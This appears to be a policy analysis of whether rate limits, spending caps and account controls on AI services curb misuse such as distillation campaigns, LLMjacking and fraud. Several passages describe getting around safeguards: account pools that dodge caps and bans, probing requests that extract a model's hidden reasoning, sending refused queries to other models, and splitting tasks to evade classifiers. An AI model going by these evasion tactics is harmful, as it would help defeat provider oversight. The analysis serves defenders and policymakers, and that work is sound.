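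Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which used about 24,000 accounts. That is about 667 exchanges over the lifetime of each account, on average. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have restricted the average account only if it lasted less than a week. Moonshot's average was much higher, at thousands of exchanges per account, because it sent 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts.

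Anthropic reports enough about several later campaigns to estimate their daily use. The last column shows how many accounts each company would have needed to sustain that use if each account were capped at 100 exchanges a day.

| Campaign | Exchanges per day | Accounts | Per account per day | Accounts needed at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 | 30,000 |
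| Zhipu, ten days in June | 77,000 | 273 | About 280 | 770 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 20,000 | 1,500 | About 13 | 200 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 30,000 | 5,380 | About 6 | 300 |

The cap would have restricted Alibaba and Zhipu but probably not Xiaomi or Moonshot, which already had many more accounts than they needed. Slowing Moonshot would have required a cap of fewer than six exchanges a day, which would have made the service useless to almost everyone else.

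These daily averages assume that every account was open for the whole period. If Xiaomi's accounts lasted only two days each, about 150 were open at a time and each sent about 133 exchanges a day, so the cap would have restricted them slightly. Moonshot's accounts averaged 56 exchanges in total, so the cap would not have affected the average account even if that account had lasted only one day.

Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts at its peak, more than eight times as many as it used. But Anthropic had already found one proxy network (a service that resells access through accounts it controls) running more than 20,000 accounts at once. A pool of 30,000 would have been unusually large but feasible.

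The extra accounts would probably not have cost Alibaba much either. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026. If an account cost $10 and lasted 20 days, Alibaba would have used up about 8,800 accounts at 860 exchanges a day, or 75,500 at 100 a day. The difference is about $670,000 over three months, which a company that trains its own frontier models can afford but a small-time fraudster could not.

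The provider can also make each exchange less useful for training, which works however many accounts the rival has. Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. This approach matters because Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. If so, halving the number they collected might have made little difference.

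### What happened after the bans

Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. The formula V = k × c × D predicts this when accounts are cheap. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in the campaigns disclosed in February, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

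Smaller operations have also recovered from bans. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. It banned the associated accounts, but the operator returned within days.

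The companies can also redirect a campaign quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting exchanges, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A pool may also serve several actors. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because proxy networks sell to many customers. The provider then can't tell from an account's total volume how much each customer is using, and a cap on the account slows all of them a little instead of stopping the worst one. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute a whole pool to an organisation before acting, rather than banning accounts one at a time. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that look like part of a resale network.

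Account pools also weaken caps on repeated attempts. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which ones would expose its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Under a cap of 100 requests a day per account, one account would have needed four months to run the tests, while 120 accounts could have finished in a day.

### Stolen keys

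Someone who steals a customer's key (the credential that lets software use an account) also gets that customer's limits. Because limits rise with spending, a large company's key can allow far more use than any account a criminal could open.

Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes incidents that Google's security business, Mandiant, investigated across several cloud and AI providers. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, summarises the largest figures:

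- In some cases, thieves ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.
- In one incident, a service that resold stolen access left the victim with almost $1 million in model costs, while its own customers paid about $60 a month for unlimited use.
- In another case, thieves made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours.

The last figure works out to at least 17 calls a second. A limit of 20 a minute would have allowed only 9,600 calls in eight hours. $100,000 is 200 times what a customer on Anthropic's lowest standard tier can spend in a month, so limits meant for new customers would have prevented most of these charges. The accounts evidently had much higher limits, or no effective limits. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's finding that one thief bypassed the rate limits on a victim's account.

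A low rate limit on a stolen key achieves little if nobody notices the theft. Heavy use produces a bill that someone will notice, but a thief who uses the key lightly can keep using it for longer. In the ShinyHunters cases described earlier, an attacker used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. At 20 requests a minute, a thief could make about 605,000 requests in three weeks, more than the thieves in Google's example made in eight hours.

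Still, this is one of the better cases for limits, because the account's owner wants them too. A company that normally spends $2,000 a month on AI can cap its spending at $3,000 and lose almost nothing. In several of the incidents, the victim's AI services were off until the thieves switched them on, so a limit of zero would not have interfered with the victim's work. Google recommends spending caps and a separate quota for each model. Limits that a company sets for itself are much better targeted than one a provider imposes on every customer, because the company knows its own normal use.

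*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how some criminals break in and others resell the access. Google expects the resellers to "rapidly siphon enterprise quotas" before victims detect them. If resold access really provides unlimited use of an advanced model for $60 a month, limits on ordinary accounts cannot raise a scammer's costs by more than that, because the scammer could buy resold access instead.

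### Resold access is often not what it claims to be

Buyers of cheap access may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that claim to sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer it. It audited three in depth, mainly by comparing their answers with those of the real models.

The team tested 24 endpoints that each claimed to provide a particular model. Eleven failed an identity test that compares a model's replies with the typical replies of known models, three more differed substantially from the official version, and ten had neither problem. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

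Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished. Fifteen had anonymous operators, so a cheated customer has nobody to complain to.

For a criminal who needs advanced help, this is a poor substitute, with r perhaps well below 1. But Zhang and colleagues found the services through academic papers that used them, and criminal resellers may be better or worse. The identity test is also probabilistic, and a model can fail it without being much less capable. Some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, while others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness. A fraudster might accept a slightly worse model if it refuses less often.

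Some resellers profit from their customers' exchanges with the models. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude for its distillation work, according to Anthropic. MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges with American models. Limits on MiniMax's own use would not have stopped it from collecting this material, because thousands of unrelated customers produced it.

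### Moving to a weaker or less guarded model

Anthropic's records include two cases where safeguards pushed users to other models. In one, filters confined the bird flu researcher described earlier to two weaker Claude models, which gave much less help. The researcher kept working with Claude, so m was close to 1, but r was low.

Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, first tried to distil the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged both models' safeguards to be weaker.

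It is less clear that Zhipu lost much by moving, since it still had access to another company's best model. The campaign came before the release of GLM-5.3, which became the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity on one widely used index. The move evidently did not prevent Zhipu from building a strong model, though this doesn't show that distillation produced the model's cybersecurity skills.

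In both cases, users switched models because the better one refused their requests, not because it limited their usage. A quota on the strongest model could also push users to a weaker one when they ran out. But the quota would have to be low enough for them to reach it, and some work, such as the grant application that Opus 5 drafted in about an hour, needs very little usage.

The chikungunya platform's developer set it up to send a competitor's model any question that Claude would refuse. The scientists using it still got an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and may have hardly noticed the switch. If one provider tightens its limits and the others don't, similar services could switch models in the same way when an allowance runs out.

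### How far behind open-weight models are

Using an open-weight model is the most complete way around a provider's limits, but these models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers measure the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

| Type of ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
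| General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General | Best available since January 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 (China) | Six to seven months | Barry, October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 (China) | Four to seven months | AISI, July 2026 |

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had reached 93 days, and it will keep growing by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Several earlier releases were between two and six months behind at launch. The research group Epoch AI found an average of four months on its own index, so a lag of three months is at the low end of the recent range.

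The lag in cybersecurity is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached in the spring. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 171 for the two leading closed models in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

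AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own hacking tasks and simulated networks to estimate that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

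Part of the gap is deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training before publishing the weights. The model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws fell modestly, from 90.5% to 81.0%.

How much the lag matters depends on the crime. Open-weight models can already write good phishing messages, so a limit on a new closed model doesn't protect anyone from a scammer who is willing to switch. Hacking a well-defended network may require skills that only the newest models have, so a limit could restrict the attacker until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken about half a year. AISI describes this period as preparation time for defenders, but keeping the limit in place for years doesn't extend it.

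Distillation could shorten the lag. If covert campaigns help Chinese developers catch up and they then publish their weights, a limit that slowed those campaigns would protect against misuse by people who never use Claude. Nobody has shown how large this effect is. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a campaign adds, and these developers also do a lot of their own research.

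### Hardware becomes the limit

Someone who runs a model without a provider has no quota but still has to pay for the chips, and the best open-weight models are very large. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese article about deploying Kimi K3, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. They cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. The weights alone are 1.4 terabytes. K3.1 Pro is the same size, and *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it.

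Few criminals will buy such a system, but they can rent one. Renting 64 chips at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour costs about $3,100 a day. They can also pay a company that hosts the model. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, so $2.4 million would buy 240 billion tokens. A hosting company can monitor its customers and limit their usage, as Anthropic does, but a customer can use the same model through another host. Smaller open-weight models need far less hardware and are good enough for much ordinary fraud.

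Open-weight models are also cheap to use for hacking. AISI estimates that one run of 100 million tokens on its simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models on other hosts, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far through the simulated network as Opus 4.5.

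For harder work, the cost can be large enough to deter some people. Users often receive a security fix some time after developers publish it, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Lee (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the model built working attacks on six recent versions in an isolated test environment, without human help, for about $1,000 each. It did not succeed with Chrome.

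Here, a delay could have prevented harm. With a monthly spending cap of $500, one account would have run out halfway, and the update might have reached most users before the cap reset. An attacker using an open-weight model doesn't have to wait and is limited only by the $1,000 cost, which is trivial for a criminal group that expects to break into many computers.

### Higher costs and greater exposure

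Defenders of limits can reply that limits can still be useful when misusers have substitutes, because a substitute costs money, often works less well and may expose the person who uses it. The evidence supports this reply much more for some actors than for others.

The argument for limits is most convincing for people with little money or skill. A casual fraudster who reaches a quota might pay $60 for resold access, get a worse model than promised and lose the service a month later. Some will give up, and others will do less damage. Because much of the harm from fraud is roughly proportional to volume, discouraging many small offenders is worthwhile even if the best-organised ones carry on. Alibaba and the other developers, by contrast, had money, staff and a strong reason to continue, and neither bans nor the need for thousands of accounts stopped them.

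Account pools can expose their users because every additional account is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each account has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing who controls it. The chance that at least one account does so is about 30% with 3,500 accounts and 95% with 30,000. A cap that forces an actor to use more accounts can therefore help investigators if they can connect the exposed account to the others. If mistakes happen per exchange rather than per account, spreading the same traffic over more accounts doesn't change the chance of exposure.

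Real investigations give some support to this idea. Anthropic noticed in February that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns. It traced some of the accounts to individual researchers, and matched Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

Public exposure did not stop these companies. Anthropic named all three in its February report and again in September. It attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in the first report and over 23 million in the second, for May to July alone. DeepSeek's figure rose from 150,000 in the first report to over 12 million in the second, for just 14 days of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but there is little sign of deterrence.

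Just Security argues that private defences fail because the companies face almost no consequences when a provider catches them. It proposes a series of US government penalties, from export restrictions to sanctions that would cut the companies off from the American financial system. The article concedes that China might retaliate, for instance by restricting rare earth exports, and that American prosecutors could hardly enforce charges against people in China. Some Chinese companies on earlier blacklists set up new subsidiaries within weeks, so substitution would be a problem for the sanctions too.

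The proposal also covers the proxy operators that supply the accounts. Penalizing them may affect ordinary misuse more than penalizing the AI developers would, because the same operators serve many kinds of customer. The studio behind the fake dating apps bought its access from such resellers. If sanctions made accounts scarcer or more expensive, the same cap would restrict fraudsters more without reducing what honest users can do.

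## How providers set limits and what they cost ordinary users

The caps in the earlier examples, such as 20 requests a minute, are much lower than the ones AI companies set for paying customers. The table shows the standard tiers of three providers, with request rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Astra models. Google shows customers their request rates only in its developer console.

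| Provider and tier | How a customer qualifies | Spending cap | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Start | Automatic, from usage history and account standing | $500 a month | 4,000 |
| Anthropic Build | Same | $1,000 a month | 10,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Same | $200,000 a month | 13,000 |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 a month | 5,000 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit | $5,000 a month | 10,000 |
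| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit | $200,000 a month | 15,000 |
| Google Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, 3 days after the first payment | $2,000 | |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, 30 days after the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | |

At 4,000 requests a minute, writing 12,000 short messages takes three minutes instead of ten hours. The dating fraud described earlier averaged about 117 messages a minute, or 3% of what Anthropic allows on its lowest standard tier. The espionage campaign made "several" requests a second, and even ten a second would be only 600 a minute. These rate limits protect the servers, but they are far too high to have slowed either operation.

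The spending caps are tighter. If each of the fraud's 2.36 million messages had cost a tenth of a cent (an invented price), the $500 cap would have stopped a single account after 500,000 messages. But OpenAI raises that cap to $200,000 a month once a customer has bought $500 of credit, which the customer can still spend. The $100,000 attack on HAWK would fit within one month's cap on OpenAI's or Anthropic's top tier.

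Google also makes customers wait for larger allowances. This is a minor inconvenience for an honest company, but it delays anyone who needs a large allowance immediately. A patient criminal can still open many accounts and let them age at the same time. For some customers, Google also limits spending over any ten minutes to $10 on Tier 1 and $200 on the higher tiers. At the $200 limit, a thief with a stolen key could spend at most $28,800 a day, well below the $100,000 that some thieves have run up.

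Anthropic also used to move customers up a tier when they bought credit, with $40 needed to reach Tier 2. According to its *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, purchases no longer move customers up, and customers can request higher limits once they use half of their current ones. This seems better for safety, because the provider can examine a customer's usage history, while a payment shows only that the customer had a working card.

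All three companies give abuse as one reason for their limits. None of them explains in its documentation how it chose the figures or how much misuse it expects the limits to prevent.

### What the official guidance covers

MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE includes limits on queries among its recommended defences, under the code AML.M0004, and links them to 16 techniques and sub-techniques. They fall into four groups:

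- copying a model, or extracting sensitive information through its answers
- finding out what kind of model it is and what outputs it can give
- testing and refining inputs that make the model fail, or searching for false answers to exploit
- overloading the service, running up its costs or flooding it with junk data

Nearly all of the catalogue's 16 entries are attacks on the model or the service, and none is about using a working model to defraud people or break into someone else's network. The catalogue therefore supports using limits against distillation and overload, but it is not evidence that limits reduce misuse that hurts third parties.

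The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, covers different dangers in its report on mitigations: help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems acting on their own. The report's section on access recommends verifying users' identities, making it hard to open several accounts, giving users different levels of access, and watching for suspicious request patterns. It suggests these measures mainly for versions of a model with weaker safeguards, such as one that lets verified medical researchers discuss dangerous pathogens.

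The Forum does not list a cap on each user's requests among these controls. Rate limits appear in its report as a way to restrain AI agents inside a closed environment, and as a condition of safety testing. Many developers give their testers higher limits than an attacker would have, so that the tests don't understate the risk. Leaving out a per-user cap makes sense for weapons, where a few good answers may be enough to help an attacker. Fraud, where volume matters more, is outside the report's scope.

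### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to estimate whether a restriction is worth its cost to legitimate users. They multiply two ratios:

value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses affected ÷ share of uses affected) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if it exceeds 1, leaving aside the cost of running it. (One sentence in their paper defines targetedness the other way up, but the formula fits the rest of their argument.)

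Suppose a provider has a million lawful accounts, each worth $1,000 a year to its owner, and 1,000 criminal accounts that each do $20,000 of harm. The value ratio is 0.02. A uniform cap restricts 2% of the lawful accounts, reducing their value by 30%, and 40% of the criminal accounts, halving the harm they do. The targetedness ratio is high, at (40 ÷ 2) × (50 ÷ 30), or about 33, but the product of the two ratios is only 0.67 because the cap prevents $4 million of harm and destroys $6 million of legitimate value.

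Using averages also makes a uniform cap look better than it is, because the lawful accounts it restricts are the heaviest users and probably get the most from the service. If those accounts are worth $5,000 each, the loss rises to $30 million and the ratio falls to 0.13. The heaviest criminal accounts may also do more harm than average, which would raise the ratio. But they are the most likely to belong to a pool that keeps each account under the cap. If criminals move 80% of the lost work elsewhere and it is 75% as effective there, the harm prevented falls from $4 million to $1.6 million.

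These figures are invented, and a provider with more criminals or less valuable customers would get a different result. The calculation shows why a cap can do more harm than good even if it restricts criminals far more often than honest users.

### Why defenders reach a cap before attackers

Security teams are among the lawful users whom limits could hurt most. A company protecting 500 programs has to search all of them for flaws, while an attacker may need a flaw in only one. Suppose searching each program takes 50 million tokens, the budget AISI allowed in some of its tests. The table compares how long each side would need at OpenAI's lowest paid limit for Astra, a million tokens a minute, and at a tenth of that.

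| Limit | Attacker, one program | Defender, 500 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens a minute | 50 minutes | 17 days |
| 100,000 tokens a minute | 8 hours | 174 days |

The tighter limit delays the attacker by a working day and the defender by five months. The real gap is probably smaller, because defenders can search their most important programs first and attackers may have to try several targets before finding a weak one.

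Anthropic loosens its limits for repetitive work by not counting most input that the model has already processed and stored. In its example, a customer who draws 80% of the input from storage can process 10 million tokens a minute under a limit of 2 million. This helps an attacker's agent that rereads its own notes as much as it helps a defender who keeps asking about the same code.

A provider often can't tell malicious users from legitimate ones by what they ask. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a question about the most effective ways to hack a network, which could come from a criminal or from someone hired to test its security.

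### The burden on lawful gun owners

Opponents of magazine limits also argue that they mainly restrict people who have done nothing wrong. In NRA-ILA's *Supreme Court Review Sought in NRA-Backed Challenge to California’s Magazine Ban* (2025), the NRA's chief executive claims that there are hundreds of millions of the kind of magazines California bans nationwide, and that tens of millions of people lawfully own them.

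How much a ten-round limit burdens each owner depends on how often someone acting in self-defence needs to fire an eleventh round without a pause. Kleck concedes that nobody knows how often that happens. If defenders fired more than ten rounds about as often as the handgun attackers in Jersey City did, the limit would matter in roughly one defensive shooting in 33. The defender would then have to reload, which takes two to four seconds, or longer without a second magazine to hand. Most owners would be only slightly burdened, though the delay could be fatal for a few.

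The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the state's ban in *Duncan v. Bonta* in 2025 without having to settle that number. According to the Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Amicus Urging SCOTUS to Grant Cert in Magazine Capacity Lawsuit* (2025), which criticises the ruling, the court held that magazines holding more than ten rounds are not "arms" under the Second Amendment's text. On that reading, the law doesn't burden a protected right. The court also relied on founding-era rules about storing gunpowder. According to the gun website CAT Outdoors, the Third Circuit dismissed the same rules as fire-safety codes.

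The challengers asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August 2025. By the middle of 2026, the justices had put it back on their agenda more than 20 times without a decision, according to *Duncan v. Bonta Nears Historic Supreme Court Action*, by Michel & Associates, a law firm that opposes the ban. On December 2, 2026, the Court heard challenges to bans on semi-automatic rifles in Connecticut and the Chicago area, and the justices appeared divided, according to *Supreme Court seems split* (Scripps News, 2026). The ruling may also affect magazine bans, according to *A Supreme Court Domino Effect* (Edwards, 2026). The Ninth Circuit's decision stands until the Court acts.

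A limit on gun magazine capacity exposes millions of owners to a small chance of a serious loss. A uniform cap on AI use mainly affects the few customers who reach it every day, since most never reach it. Those few can ask for a higher limit, and the provider can raise it without changing anyone else's, so a provider can choose whom to restrict much more precisely than a legislature can.

### Four ways to design a limit

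| Design | What it limits | Who bears most of the burden | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform cap | Total use by every account | Heavy lawful users | An account pool |
| Cap that rises with verified identity | Use by people the provider can't identify | People without accepted documents, or who need privacy | Stolen identities |
| Cap on one risky capability | Requests of a dangerous kind, such as writing attack code | Security professionals and some scientists | Splitting the work into innocent-looking steps |
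| Volume alarm | Nothing until a reviewer acts | Users whose text reviewers read, and the provider's staff | Staying below the threshold |

A uniform cap is cheap to run and doesn't require the provider to judge anyone's intentions. It works well for protecting servers, because an honest request uses as much capacity as a hostile one. As a defence against misuse, it has the problem shown in the worked example above, and tightening the cap makes that problem worse.

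Tying the cap to identity makes extra accounts more expensive, and that expense is what affects operators of account pools most. Anthropic already demands proof of identity from accounts that appear to belong to a resale network, which burdens fewer people than checking everyone. Payment tiers are a poor substitute because criminals can pay as easily as anyone else.

Identity checks can also fail. MITRE describes a man who filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California from 2020 to 2021. He got past ID.me's automated identity checks with stolen personal details, forged driving licences and photographs of himself in wigs, and collected at least $3.4 million before going to prison. Someone that determined could open several "verified" AI accounts, though each would take more work than an ordinary one. The Forum also warns that identity checks have to be weighed against privacy.

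A cap on one risky capability doesn't restrict people who use the system for other things. Classification mistakes can also disrupt users less under a cap than under outright refusal. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts requests into types) wrongly flags 1% of ordinary programming requests, and the provider allows 20 flagged requests a day. A programmer who sends 500 requests a day has about five flagged and stays well under the cap. A professional tester who sends 300 genuine hacking requests a day reaches it almost immediately, so the provider needs to exempt people with a good reason to send such requests.

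Some providers vet people for a particular kind of use, as Anthropic currently does with its verification programme for cybersecurity work. Such a programme could exempt defenders from the cap while keeping it for anonymous users. It would help established security companies more than a volunteer who maintains free software and has no employer to vouch for them. The Forum acknowledges that attackers can also get past the classifiers by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

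Current limits differ between models, but the reasons may have little to do with risk. On its lowest standard tier, Anthropic gives Claude Fable a quarter of Opus 5.5's token allowance, and Google sets tighter limits for experimental models. More capable models are usually more expensive to run, so computing capacity could explain both differences. OpenAI suggests that companies building on its models consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for trusted customers, which is closer to a cap on a risky capability.

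A volume alarm lets the customer keep using the service while someone reviews the account. For spending, OpenAI offers both an alert, which notifies the customer but leaves the service running, and a hard limit, which blocks further requests. An alarm for misuse would notify the provider's staff instead of the customer.

The main drawbacks of reviewing accounts that exceed the threshold are the staff time it takes and the loss of privacy for users. If 0.5% of a million accounts exceed the threshold in a month and each review takes 20 minutes, the provider needs about ten full-time reviewers. It can reduce the work by raising the threshold for customers it has already cleared.

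Providers can also keep an alarm's threshold secret, because customers don't need to know what volume triggers a review. Customers do need to know their hard limits to plan their work, so anyone with an account pool can learn exactly how much each account may send. Anderljung and Hazell argue that detection often works best when its details are secret, and point out that speed cameras are much less effective once drivers know where they are.

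If an alarm only flags accounts for review, misuse continues until the review. A provider can reduce it by slowing flagged accounts in the meantime, because caps and detection multiply each other's effect. Suppose the alarm goes off at 2,000 messages a day and reviews take two days. A scammer who keeps up that pace sends another 4,000 messages before the ban, but only 200 if the provider cuts flagged accounts to 100 a day. An honest customer who sets off the alarm is slowed for two days and then gets a higher threshold. Under a uniform cap of 2,000 a day, the same customer would be restricted every day, while a scammer with ten accounts could send 20,000 a day.
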